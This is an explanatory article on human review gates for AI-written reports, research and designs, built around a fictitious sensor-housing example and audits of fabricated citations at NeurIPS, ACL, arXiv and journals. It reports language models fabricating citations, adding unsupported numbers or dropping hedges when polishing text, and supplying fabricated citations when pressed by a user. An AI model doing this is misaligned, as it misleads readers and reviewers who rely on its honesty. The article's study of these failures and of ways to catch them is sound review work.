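# Human review gates for AI-derived content: source fidelity, scientific accuracy, engineering and verification

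## What is a human review gate, and what does it decide?

A human review gate is a point in a workflow that content cannot pass until a named person has recorded a decision on it. Organisations use these gates for reports, research claims, designs, code and mathematical proofs that an AI system has written or helped to write. If the reviewer accepts the content, the recorded decision is a sign-off, which means the reviewer takes responsibility for accepting one version of the content for one stated purpose.

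For technical content, the decision usually depends on whether the content agrees with the sources it cites, whether it is scientifically correct, whether people can build it and run it safely, and whether the checks on it tested what it claims. Each question requires different knowledge, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. Most experience with gates comes from software, aerospace and publishing, and predates current AI systems. There appear to be few trials of a complete system that applies all four gates to AI-derived content.

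In this entirely fictitious example, a company wants a housing for an outdoor sensor, and an AI system drafts the proposal. The draft recommends a polymer, cites a paper for the statement that the polymer "withstands 120 °C", and concludes that the housing will last ten years.

### The parts of a gate

A gate starts with an entry condition that defines when the content is ready for review. Under *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rulebook for systems engineering, each major review takes place when the work is mature enough to meet the entrance criteria, regardless of the calendar. For the sensor housing, the entry condition might be that the reviewer has the full text of the cited paper, the written requirements and the calculation behind the ten-year figure. Reviews that follow the calendar tend to go wrong. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Michael Fagan, who devised software inspections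 at IBM, describes how people signed requirements documents when the deadline arrived, rarely with a clear understanding of what the documents contained.

The reviewer also needs a version that stays fixed during the review, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards what the reviewer accepted. Under NASA's rules, a document due for approval must be at least a final draft when it reaches the review. It becomes the baseline for controlling later changes only after the team has made the changes that the review approved. AI drafting makes it easy to alter the text by mistake, since a request for smoother wording can produce a new paragraph with a condition missing. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts in which any revision that adds a metric, method, comparison, citation or interpretation goes back through the evidence checks.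 Fagan's original procedure called for a full reinspection once rework had touched more than five percent of the material. That threshold suits AI-revised prose badly, because deleting "for six hours" after "120 °C" removes only three words but turns a test result into a general property of the polymer.

A review gate also has a named reviewer. At NASA, a designated decision authority closes the review by signing a memo. *Be transparent*, guidance on AI-assisted research from the journal publisher Frontiers, tells researchers not to delegate acceptance or rejection to an AI tool. Jha and colleagues likewise let language models flag gaps and recommend revisions, but only the "manuscript owner" can approve. This owner is the accountable human author, who also supplies the evidence and directs the drafting. Their eight approval points are therefore real gates, but the reviewer has little independence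 from the author's reasoning, interests and authority.

The reviewer should have one question to answer. Fagan reports that adding even one more objective to an inspection markedly reduced the number of defects found. He gives no figures, and his own firm taught the process, but the advice is easy to follow.

No-pass criteria are conditions that the organisation sets in advance and that block acceptance whatever the content's other merits. In *Paper Pilot*, a missing dataset, an untraceable figure or an unsupported number stops the manuscript at the evidence gate, and a fabricated result or an overclaim stops it at the claim gate. For the housing, a sensible criterion would be to block any lifetime figure without evidence that covers sunlight and moisture as well as heat. Organisations write these conditions down beforehand because pressure to release is greatest at the moment of decision.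 In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), Fagan called a checkpoint without exit criteria "too negotiable to be useful for process control".

Last comes the decision, which takes one of five forms:

- Accept: the frozen version goes forward for its stated purpose.
- Accept after named edits: the reviewer lists the exact changes, and someone confirms them before release.
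- Return: the drafter reworks the content, and the new version comes back through the gate.
- Reject: the content goes no further.
- Escalate: the reviewer lacks the knowledge or the authority to decide, and passes the matter to someone who has it.

A gate is most likely to let problems through when it accepts work with conditions, because the work moves on while the conditions stay open. NASA allows this and calls the conditions "liens", which a project must clear within an agreed time. It counts a review as complete only when the parties have agreed on what to do about every discrepancy, and it requires the project to track each action until it is closed.

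Several useful practices resemble gates but are not gates. Optional feedback is one, because the author can ignore it. Fagan drew this contrast between inspections and the looser "walk-throughs" common at the time, in which the owner of the material ran the meeting, participants discussed design alternatives as well as errors, and nobody had to follow up. In his study, inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than walked-through code during equivalent testing, though this is a single comparison by the method's inventor. Monitoring after release is not a gate either, because it catches faults only after people have relied on the work. In the housing example, that means cracked units coming back from the field in the third year. An author's check of their own work belongs before the gate, perhaps as an entry condition, because someone who misread the paper while drafting is likely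 to misread it again while checking. The same applies to a model rechecking its own draft and, to some degree, to the employee who wrote the prompt and has come to like the result.

### Four questions, four ways to fail

| Gate | What the reviewer decides | What the reviewer compares |
|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | Whether each claim agrees with its cited source, including the source's scope, strength and conditions | The claim and the source |
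| Scientific accuracy | Whether the claim is right, whatever its cited source reports | The claim and all the relevant evidence |
| Engineering review | Whether the design meets its requirements, fits the system around it and fails safely | The design, its requirements and its surroundings |
| Verification | Whether the tests, calculations, proofs or reproductions bear out the stated claim | The claim and the thing the check was run on |

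The sensor proposal can pass any of these and fail another. If the cited paper states without qualification that the polymer withstands 120 °C, but later studies found that the grade on sale softens well below that, the claim is faithful to its source but wrong. Alternatively, the polymer might withstand 120 °C, but the cited paper studied a different polymer with a similar name. The claim would then be correct, but the paper wouldn't support it, and a reader who relied on the paper for some other property would be misled.

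The housing could fail even if the claim and citation are both sound, because the polymer expands and contracts more than the metal insert that holds the sensor and cracks around it after a few hundred cold nights. The source doesn't mention inserts, so someone who knows about mouldings has to notice the problem. A good design can also be tested badly. If the claim is about a moulded housing with corners, screw holes and a seal, but the laboratory heated flat strips of the polymer, the result is weak evidence about the housing, however carefully the laboratory took its readings.

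Different questions need different checks. *Be transparent* sets out a method for each kind of AI output: looking up a citation and reading the abstract, rerunning a statistical calculation in code, running a program on data with known outcomes, and comparing a factual claim with a primary source. It also states what each check establishes, which is good practice, but it overstates what the citation check can show. Reading an abstract will confirm that a paper exists and what it is about, but it may well not reveal that the specimens spent only six hours at 120 °C, which is the fact that matters for the housing.

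### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. According to NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, verification proves whether "the product was done right" and validation proves whether "the right product was done". Verification gathers evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in the written requirements. Validation checks the product against what users and other stakeholders expect. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* adds that validation testing takes place under realistic or simulated conditions, to see whether the product suits the typical user.

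Either activity may use test, analysis, inspection or demonstration, so the method of a check does not show which activity it belongs to. The two differ in the standard used for comparison. *Verification (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, gives an international definition that refers to objective evidence that "specified" requirements "have been fulfilled". The word "specified" means that verification takes the requirement as given.

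If the housing's specification reads "The housing shall keep its shape for 1,000 hours at 120 °C" and sample housings pass that test in an oven, the requirement is verified. But the buyer wanted a sensor that works on a mast for ten years, and the oven test doesn't include ultraviolet light, rain or frost. NASA's handbook discusses systems that pass verification and then fail validation, which can lead to redesign, delay or cancellation. To prevent this, it recommends writing a solid description, early on, of how people will use the system, and talking to those people often while the requirements are being developed. Validation formally follows verification at each level of a product, but the handbook advises starting it as early as possible because early corrections cost less.

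If one AI system writes both the requirement and the design, the two may well agree with each other, so a clean verification result gives the buyer very little information. A person therefore has to ask where the requirement came from.

### Where gates come from

The most fully specified precursor of the human review gate is Fagan's 1976 procedure for inspecting software. Fagan had come from hardware, where an error in silicon meant scrapping the part, and he spent three and a half years adapting careful examination to programs. His procedure uses about four people: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the designer, the coder and a tester. Work enters the inspection only once it has met the exit criteria of the previous stage. After an overview, each person studies the material alone. The team then meets for no more than two hours at a time, because people detect fewer errors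 after that. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud until the team has covered every piece of logic, while the moderator records and classifies each error. The author fixes the errors after the meeting, and the moderator confirms every fix.

Fagan also measured how well the gate worked by dividing the errors an inspection found by all the errors present beforehand, a figure now often called the catch rate. On a program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit testing found another 8, while acceptance testing and six months of use found none. The inspections therefore caught 82% of the errors that were eventually found. Fagan cautioned that IBM's results could not represent every situation, and IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977) told each site to set its own exit criteria and checklists. He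 also insisted that managers never use inspection results to appraise programmers, presumably because programmers who feared being judged on their errors would hide them.

Aerospace contributed the practice of reviewing a project in stages. A NASA project passes through a series of reviews, including those of the mission concept, requirements, preliminary design, detailed design and readiness for flight. At key points, management decides whether the project may enter its next phase. For each review, NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria* lists what software teams must finish beforehand, what the panel will examine, and what the panel must agree before the review can close. Aerospace has also taken up Fagan's inspections. Kelly, Sherif and Hops record that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory adapted them to its own software work in 1987.

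Journal peer review brought in referees from outside the author's institution. They advise, and an editor decides whether to accept the manuscript. Referees seldom rerun the experiment, so acceptance is a judgement on the manuscript more than on the underlying data. Two-person approval is narrower and stricter. In a bank, one employee prepares a large payment and another releases it. In a hospital, one nurse draws up a high-risk drug and a colleague checks the dose before the patient receives it. This prevents anyone from completing the dangerous step alone, provided the second person recalculates the dose instead of just initialling it.

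### What AI changes

Earlier review processes were all designed on the assumption that writing was slow. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Kusumegi and colleagues that associates the adoption of language models with increases in paper production of 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the scientific field. This association does not show how much of the increase the models caused, or whether the extra papers are any good. But somebody has to review those papers, and review has not sped up to match. Fagan's teams inspected about 150 lines of systems code an hour, which a coding model now writes in minutes.

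A clumsy or vague passage in a human draft often marks where the writer was unsure, but AI prose tends to be equally smooth whether or not anything supports it. Jha and colleagues point out that a manuscript can be coherent, well formatted and full of citations while its numbers have no link to any result. They tested two commercial models under pressure to cover a topic. Without special rules, the models fabricated up to 25% of their citations and never flagged a gap in the evidence. When instructed to tie every claim to supplied evidence, the same models fabricated none and left visible placeholders. A program scored the citations, so the experiment supports using the instructions but doesn't show how many fabricated citations a human reviewer would have caught. Automation bias, the tendency to scrutinize a machine's output less than the evidence warrants, could lower that number.

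When an AI system writes the draft, the author is the hardest part of the review to replace. Fagan's meeting worked because the coder had to explain the design in their own words to its designer, and much of the error-finding happened during that explanation. Published papers have always left gaps that readers fill by writing to the authors. When Liu and colleagues examined 23 machine-learning papers from 2024, they found that the text fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 details that experts had listed as necessary for reproducing the work. An AI system will also answer questions about its draft, but the answer is new text, with no guarantee that it matches whatever produced the original sentence. If asked what "withstands 120 °C" meant, the system may supply a test duration that appears in no source, and the employee who commissioned the proposal may never have known what the phrase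 meant. The reviewer has to recover the meaning from the cited paper, the data and the calculation, so the entry condition has to include them.

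## How does a reviewer check that AI-derived content says what its sources say?

The source-fidelity reviewer opens each cited source and checks the content against it claim by claim. Most evidence on how this check fails comes from publishing, where conferences, journals and preprint servers have found invented references in papers that had already passed review. That evidence concerns a single gate, usually one that wasn't designed to check citations.

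### The claim-by-claim check

The reviewer starts by splitting the text into claims, because a sentence can be half right. "The polymer withstands 120 °C, so the housing will last ten years" contains a statement about a material, a prediction about a product, and a claim that the second follows from the first. Jha and colleagues count as a claim any sentence or clause that asserts a fact, procedure, result, interpretation, comparison, limitation or contribution. They skip purely transitional sentences. In their system, a language model proposes the list and a person confirms that it is complete, which matters because nobody checks a claim that is missing from the list. They also label each claim as a grounded fact, an inference, an assumption or a placeholder for missing information. A fact needs a passage in a source, whereas an inference needs sound premises and a valid step from them to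 the conclusion. The finished list can start a claim register, the table that records each claim with its evidence, status and approver.

The reviewer should next confirm that the source exists and that the title, authors, venue, year and identifier all belong to it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, describes a reference whose title and venue matched a real publication although every listed author was wrong. They were all prominent in the field, so a specialist skimming the list would have seen only familiar names. People named in a citation can often say whether it is real, but they may not know that anyone has cited them. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the scholar Sarah Richardson learned of an invented citation involving her work only when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to her.

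A mismatch may also be an ordinary mistake. The computing-education audit started with 464 suspicious references and, after cautious manual checking, classified 30 of them, in 14 papers, as invented. A reviewer can correct a wrong page number, but if the cited work doesn't exist, the claim has lost its support.

The reviewer then opens the full text, finds the sentence, table or figure that is supposed to support the claim, and notes its location. A keyword search is a good start but is not enough on its own. In the polymer paper, a search for "120 °C" might lead to the oven test or to a paragraph about drying the pellets before moulding. If the passage only repeats an earlier paper's finding, the reviewer should go to the earlier paper, since the later one may have misreported it.

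With the passage in hand, the reviewer compares four things:

- Population: who or what the researchers studied, such as adults over 65 or one grade of a polymer.
- Quantity: the number, its unit and what it counts.
- Conditions: the duration, dose, temperature, setting or comparison behind the result.
- Certainty: whether the source reports a measurement, an estimate, an association or a guess.

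Press accounts of some citation audits at Columbia University show how easily these details shift. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI there, led a screening of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. In 林's (2026) interview with Topaz, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, the rate of fabricated references rises more than twelvefold, from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* instead gives the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference, which rose roughly tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277. Both can be right because a paper may contain several fabricated references, but writing that "fabricated references rose twelvefold, to one in 277 papers" would confuse the two measures. The interview also describes open-access papers in PubMed Central, a free full-text archive, while the newspaper describes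 papers indexed in PubMed, a much larger database.

Certainty tends to grow in the same way. Topaz's team called a later study of science and engineering papers an evaluation of "possibly fabricated" references, but the university's press release, which appears in Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), has "fake" in its headline. Two experts examined a random sample of 400 references that the team's software had flagged. They confirmed 85.8% as fabricated and did not confirm the rest, about one in seven.

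A draft can report a passage accurately and still mislead if it leaves out a qualification from elsewhere in the source. Reviewers therefore read the methods, footnotes and limitations around any passage that supports an important claim. Topaz says in the interview that his study established the rise but not its cause, and that paper mills and changes in indexing and peer review also contributed. A draft that presented his figures as a measure of the harm AI has done would misrepresent him, even if it quoted them correctly.

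Finally, the reviewer marks the claim:

- Supported: the source backs every part of the claim, at the same strength.
- Partly supported: the source backs a narrower or weaker claim.
- Unsupported: the source has nothing that bears the claim out.
- Contradicted: the source reports something that conflicts with the claim.

If the reviewer can't get the full text, the claim gets no mark, and the content shouldn't pass until someone has read the source or removed the claim.

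To return to the sensor housing, suppose the cited paper reports that flat strips of the polymer showed no visible distortion after six hours at 120 °C in dry air, and that strips left in water for a week swelled. The reviewer might mark the proposal's claims like this:

| Claim in the proposal | What the cited paper reports | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have tested the polymer at 120 °C | An oven test at 120 °C | Supported |
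| The polymer withstands 120 °C | No visible distortion after six hours in dry air | Partly supported |
| The housing will last ten years | Nothing about service life | Unsupported |
| Moisture does not affect the polymer | Swelling after a week in water | Contradicted |

The drafter can correct the temperature claim by writing "strips of the polymer showed no visible distortion after six hours at 120 °C in dry air". The new sentence is faithful to the paper, though much less useful to a buyer who wants a housing that lasts for years. The reviewer must also check where else the proposal used the old claim. If the ten-year calculation assumed that the polymer could stay at 120 °C indefinitely, the calculation will still be wrong after the sentence is corrected. None of the evidence for the lifetime figure covers sunlight or moisture, so the figure also meets the no-pass criterion from the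 start of the example, and the reviewer returns the proposal.

### Why a working link proves so little

A working link shows that something exists at that address, but not that it is the work named or that anything in it supports the claim. The citation benchmark by Jha and colleagues suggests how much a link check could miss.

The researchers set three drafting tasks. In each, a model received four real papers and had to write a related-work section of about 600 words on six named subtopics. None of the four papers covered the last two subtopics, but the researchers required at least one citation for every subtopic. They ran each task under two conditions. In the "ungated" condition, the model could draw on any literature it knew. In the "gated" condition, it could cite only the supplied papers, was forbidden to invent sources, and had to leave a visible placeholder wherever support was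 missing. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote ten drafts per task in each condition and the more capable gpt-5.2 wrote five, for a total of 90 drafts.

"Gated" here meant drafting rules in a prompt, and no human reviewer took part.

| Model and condition | Fabricated citations | Unsupported subtopics left as placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, ungated | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| gpt-4o-mini, gated | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
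| gpt-5.2, ungated | 34 of 135 (25%) | 0 of 30 |
| gpt-5.2, gated | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

All 34 fabricated citations came from gpt-5.2. Seven had identifiers that led nowhere. The other 27 attached the wrong author or year to a real paper's identifier, and in one case the identifier led to an unrelated paper on bioinformatics. A reviewer who only clicked the links would have passed those 27, or 79% of the fabrications. gpt-4o-mini invented no citations, but it wrote confident, uncited prose on all 60 subtopics that its sources didn't cover. A reviewer who checked only the reference list would have found nothing wrong, which is another reason to begin with the claims.

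The gated drafts had no fabrications among one model's 60 citations or the other's 108. This is encouraging, but the true rate for either model could still be a few percent. More importantly, the scoring program checked identifiers, authors and years, but not whether a paper supported the sentence that cited it, so a gated draft could have misrepresented a supplied paper and still received a perfect score.

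Two preliminary experiments by the same team suggest that models can make faithful text unfaithful when they edit it for style. The researchers gave the models an approved, suitably cautious paragraph and asked for something "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions made without the drafting rules added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a hedge, as did 28 of the 45 made with the rules. The paragraphs were synthetic and the sample was small, but the result supports sending text back through the review gate after style edits.

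The other experiment tested whether the models followed the rules under social pressure. After a model left placeholders, the user replied that the editor would not accept them and wanted real citations. The weaker model then supplied a fabricated or unapproved citation for 26 of 36 unsupported subtopics, compared with 2 of 24 for the stronger one. An employee with a deadline could easily send the same message in good faith, and the reviewer would see only the completed reference list.

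### Invented references at NeurIPS 2025

In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, published a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI research. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported at least 100 confirmed fake citations in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analysed GPTZero's data, counts 53 affected papers, each reviewed by three to five people. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* counts 51.

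Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero's software flagged any reference it could not find or could match only in part, and a staff member then checked every flag. Some references were entirely invented, with a nonexistent author, title or journal. Others changed the details of a real paper, for instance by expanding an author's initials into a guessed first name or by adding co-authors. GPTZero benefits from alarm about such cases, but it published the full text of the references, so readers can check them. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, apologised publicly for invented references in an accepted paper he had co-authored.

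The organisers had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, so the instruction alone did not stop these references. We can't calculate a catch rate from the scan, because it covered only accepted papers and nobody has counted the invented references that reviewers did catch. These reviewers were also judging novelty, method and results. A reviewer who had an afternoon just to check the reference list might do considerably better.

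The NeurIPS board replied, in a statement that Goldman printed in full, that the implications needed much more work. It argued that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it for a formatted reference. Heloise Stevance, an Oxford astrophysicist who builds AI systems for sky surveys, described this as effectively a "who cares" attitude in *Computers can help us to do science, but they can’t understand it*.

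The board is right about scientific accuracy, since a garbled reference doesn't make an experiment wrong. At the source-fidelity gate, though, the claim that relied on the reference has no support until someone finds the real source. The board's example fits a garbled entry for a real paper, which an author can fix in minutes, but not a reference to a work that never existed. The harm also depends on what the reference supported. Losing a citation from a list of background reading matters little, but the argument may fail if the citation supported a key assumption or a baseline figure.

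A single invented reference seems too little reason to distrust a whole paper. Thomas Dietterich of the preprint server arXiv took a harsher view when he explained its penalties, saying in a statement quoted by 404 Media that if authors clearly did not check a model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". But Topaz began his audits after a chatbot added an invented reference to a commentary he was polishing. He knew the risk and had checked all his citations, yet he missed the fake one until the journal's editor questioned it. An isolated case can therefore get past a careful author, and it is rather weak evidence of how that author handled the data.

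Several invented references in one paper are stronger evidence of neglect than a single one. In the Columbia audit of science and engineering papers, most affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but 27 papers with five or more accounted for over a third of the total. Topaz argues that editors should treat these two groups differently. A review gate can do so and still block acceptance over one invented reference until someone corrects it and rechecks the claim. Several invented references are a reason to reject the content or recheck every source.

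### How conferences, arXiv and journals have responded

The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) says the organisers could retract the affected papers, let the authors correct them, or reject such papers without review in future. Since then, publishers have mostly become stricter with new submissions and done little about old ones.

The firmest response came from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose program chairs rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted because final checks found citations to literature that doesn't exist (ACL, 2026). Software flagged possible problems, and senior members of the program committee confirmed that the references did not exist. The chairs applied the rule whether a person or a model had written the reference, and the affected papers had to go through the normal resubmission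 process. Reviewers had already found many nonexistent references, leading to other rejections, but the final check caught papers that ordinary peer review had missed. The check had a clear criterion for rejection and people accountable for the decision, so it comes close to a true review gate, although it tested only whether the references existed.

NeurIPS has also become stricter in its 2026 conference handbook, which makes authors responsible for every reference and states that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct (NeurIPS, 2026). GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that ICLR, another large AI conference, had hired the company to check submissions during peer review.

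arXiv can now suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. arXiv finds cases with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. After the suspension, some authors stay restricted until they have submitted, typically three times, work that has passed peer review elsewhere. Research-integrity specialists in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the policy but doubted that anyone could police it at scale. The threshold also leaves out most failures of source fidelity. Citing a real paper for a finding it doesn't contain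 will rarely be incontrovertible evidence of AI generation, because people misread papers too.

Journals have been slow to correct the published record. At the time of the *Lancet* audit, 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted. Publishers had retracted two of the 619 affected papers in the science and engineering audit. However, Korea JoongAng Daily reports that *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper on fake-news detection because of odd wording and many irrelevant or incorrectly cited references. Researchers at a Korean state institute also withdrew their own paper after eleven of its references turned out to be fabricated.

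### Real sources that don't support the claim

Most large audits count references to works that don't exist, because software can search for a title far more easily than it can judge an argument. These fabricated references are still rare but are increasing quickly. In the Columbia study of science and engineering papers, the share with at least one rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. It also found that preprint moderation and journal review caught only a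 fraction of them.

According to the press release, another Columbia paper found 37.2 fabricated references per 10,000 preprints on the medical server medRxiv, compared with 16.4 per 10,000 peer-reviewed articles. Peer review may explain some of that gap, but the preprints and articles could differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't measure how many fabricated references reviewers caught.

These figures are a lower bound on source-fidelity failures, because they don't measure how often a real source fails to support the claim beside it. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools, which retrieve real papers and use code to verify each citation. He concludes that such tools almost never invent a reference. They still make small errors in bibliographic details and cite real papers for claims those papers don't support. As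 more drafters use these tools and automated citation checkers, reviewers should find fewer invented references and will need to spend more of their time comparing claims with the source passages.

People also misreported real sources before AI. Topaz describes earlier citation problems as mostly careless errors, such as a wrong page number or a misreported finding from a real article. Any rate of unsupported claims in AI-written text therefore needs a human baseline from the same field, with reviewers using the same marks for both. A strict reviewer might mark a claim "partly supported" because it omits a condition, while a lenient one would ignore the omission. That difference alone could make AI text look much worse or much better than human text.

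Of these studies, the benchmark by Jha and colleagues comes closest to such a measurement. Without drafting rules, the models covered all 90 unsupported subtopics. With the rules, they covered two. The researchers deliberately chose subtopics that lacked support, so the figures show how models behave when evidence is missing and don't measure how often this happens in ordinary reports.

In one Korean case, a journal retracted a government-funded study of China's space industry after an examination found errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. One of the sources was a Chinese government policy document on eye health. A link to that document could have worked, and a search of government publications might have confirmed its title and date. To find the error, someone had to open the document and check whether it was relevant to the space industry.

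## How does a reviewer judge whether a scientific claim is right?

The scientific-accuracy reviewer treats the cited source as one piece of evidence, which may be badly done, out of date or contradicted by better work. This reviewer has to know the field, whereas a careful outsider can do most of a source-fidelity check.

Most of the evidence on how well people judge whether a scientific claim is right comes from journals and conferences, and most of it predates current AI systems. The closest test on AI-derived content is a January 2026 study in which experts graded Google Gemini's proposed solutions to open mathematical problems. All of this evidence concerns a single gate.

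### The order of work

The reviewer first writes down the question the content is supposed to answer, using the wording of the original request because the draft may have replaced a hard question with an easier one. For example, if a buyer asks how long a sensor housing will last on a mast, a draft that shows only that the housing's polymer tolerates heat doesn't answer the question, even if its evidence is flawless. This step comes first because it takes a few minutes and can make the rest of the review unnecessary.

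The reviewer next asks whether the method, even if carried out well, could support the conclusion. The checks depend on the field. For medical trials, *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* offers less experienced reviewers a mnemonic, RAMbo, that starts with randomisation and attrition. The reviewer asks whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether they hid the next assignment from the people enrolling patients, whether the groups were alike at the start, and then whether the researchers followed up enough of the patients. Each check guards against a particular wrong inference. For example, if doctors can see that the next patient will get the new drug, they may hold back the sickest patients, and the drug will then look better than it is.

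If the method could work, the reviewer judges how sound the source is by checking whether the journal has corrected or retracted it, how large the sample was, whether anyone has repeated the result, and who paid for the work. A supplier's brochure and an independent laboratory may report the same figure for a polymer, but the supplier chose which tests to publish.

Reviewers need to search separately for contrary evidence, because nothing in the draft will lead them to a paper it leaves out. For the housing, a reviewer might search for the polymer's name together with "cracking", "embrittlement" or "water uptake". Human writers have long cited selectively too. Wessely, Joyce and Rabe-Hesketh examined 89 overviews of research on chronic fatigue syndrome (Peer Review Congress, *1997 Abstracts*). Only 3.4% of the overviews described how their authors had searched the literature, and the specialties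 that authors cited varied with their own discipline and nationality. An overview could therefore summarize its sources faithfully and still leave out much of the evidence.

The reviewer searches for earlier work last, and only if the content claims to be new. This search can take longer than all the other checks combined, and for many documents novelty doesn't matter. For example, the buyer of a sensor housing has no reason to care whether somebody else used the same polymer first.

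An organisation could reasonably set these no-pass criteria for the gate:

- The content answers a different question from the one asked and doesn't tell the reader.
- The method could not support the conclusion, however carefully the researchers applied it.
- A claim that matters rests on a retracted source or on one that later work has overturned.
- The reviewer knows of credible contrary evidence that the content omits.
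- The content calls a result new or first, and nobody has recorded a search for earlier work.

Disagreement between good studies should not block acceptance of a draft that reports it, but a draft that picks a side without explanation is inaccurate. A reviewer who can't tell whether the studies are good should escalate the claim to someone who can.

### Ten years of service from a six-hour test

Suppose the drafter has corrected the housing proposal to report the six-hour oven test at 120 °C faithfully, but still concludes that a housing will last ten years at ordinary outdoor temperatures. That conclusion needs an argument, because ten years is more than 14,000 times as long as the test.

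There is a respectable argument of this kind. Chemical degradation usually runs faster at high temperature, so engineers often use a short hot test to stand in for long service at a lower temperature. The Arrhenius equation gives the speed-up as

exp[(E/R) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where the temperatures are in kelvin, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction responds to heat.

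The reviewer can calculate the result for different values of E, assuming an average of 25 °C on the mast. If E is 80 kilojoules per mole, the speed-up is about 2,400, and six hours in the oven correspond to 20 months of service. If E is 100, the speed-up is about 17,000, and the same six hours correspond to nearly twelve years. Whether the ten-year claim holds therefore depends on a modest difference in E, which the cited paper doesn't report.

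Knowing E would not be enough to judge the claim either. The equation applies only if the same reaction limits the polymer's life at both temperatures, which may not be true. The researchers looked for visible distortion, and a plastic can lose most of its strength while keeping its shape. The oven test also left out moisture and sunlight.

The reviewer should ask for ageing data. A laboratory would hold samples at several temperatures until their strength fell to a preset limit, and would expose other samples to ultraviolet light and moisture. If a plot of the logarithm of the time to failure against 1/T is a straight line, its slope gives E and the extrapolation has some basis. Until such data exist, the reviewer returns the proposal or accepts a version without the lifetime figure. The housing may well last ten years, but the proposal gives the buyer no good reason to believe that it will,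 and the reviewer doesn't have to show that it will fail early.

### Screening 700 Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom has collected in an online database. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report running Gemini on the 700 problems that the database then listed as open. An AI check, working in ordinary mathematical prose, narrowed the results to 212 candidate solutions. Human experts then assessed whether the candidates were correct and new, and were able to grade 200 of them.

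| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 | | 100% |
| Candidates that the AI check selected | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Candidates that experts could grade | 200 | 94.3% | 28.6% |
| Correct under some reading of the problem | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 38.5% | 0.7% |

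The AI check let through 137 flawed solutions alongside the 63 technically correct ones. Fifty of the 63 did not answer the intended question, and checking every step of their arguments would not have revealed this. Of the other 13, eight turned out to have solutions in the existing literature. A reviewer who checked only whether the reasoning was valid would have passed all 63, including 58 that were not new answers to the intended problem.

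The experts judged only the solutions that the AI check selected, so the figures don't show how many sound solutions the check rejected. Feng and colleagues suggest that the problems they resolved had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were hard, so the success rate is a poor guide to harder problems. The results also come from one system at one date. A stronger model could produce very different percentages, though the kinds of failure are likely to stay relevant for longer.

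Feng and colleagues found it harder to establish whether a solution was already in the literature than to check whether it was correct. A proof is a finite text that an expert can check step by step, but an earlier solution could be anywhere in the literature. It may use different notation, appear in passing in a paper on another subject, or follow in two lines from a more general theorem. Even a long search that finds nothing is therefore only moderate evidence that the solution is new.

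They had to revise their own paper for this reason. They first posted it on 29 January 2026, and by the third version, a week later, they had reclassified Problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, which reduced the number of autonomous solutions to five. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing the source. Asking the model for its sources won't reliably expose this, since it may have no record of where the argument came from.

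The wording of a novelty claim should match the search behind it. A reviewer can check and accept "We searched these two databases with these terms and asked two specialists, and found no earlier solution", but not "This is the first solution", because that is a claim about every paper ever written.

### What did Problem 728 ask?

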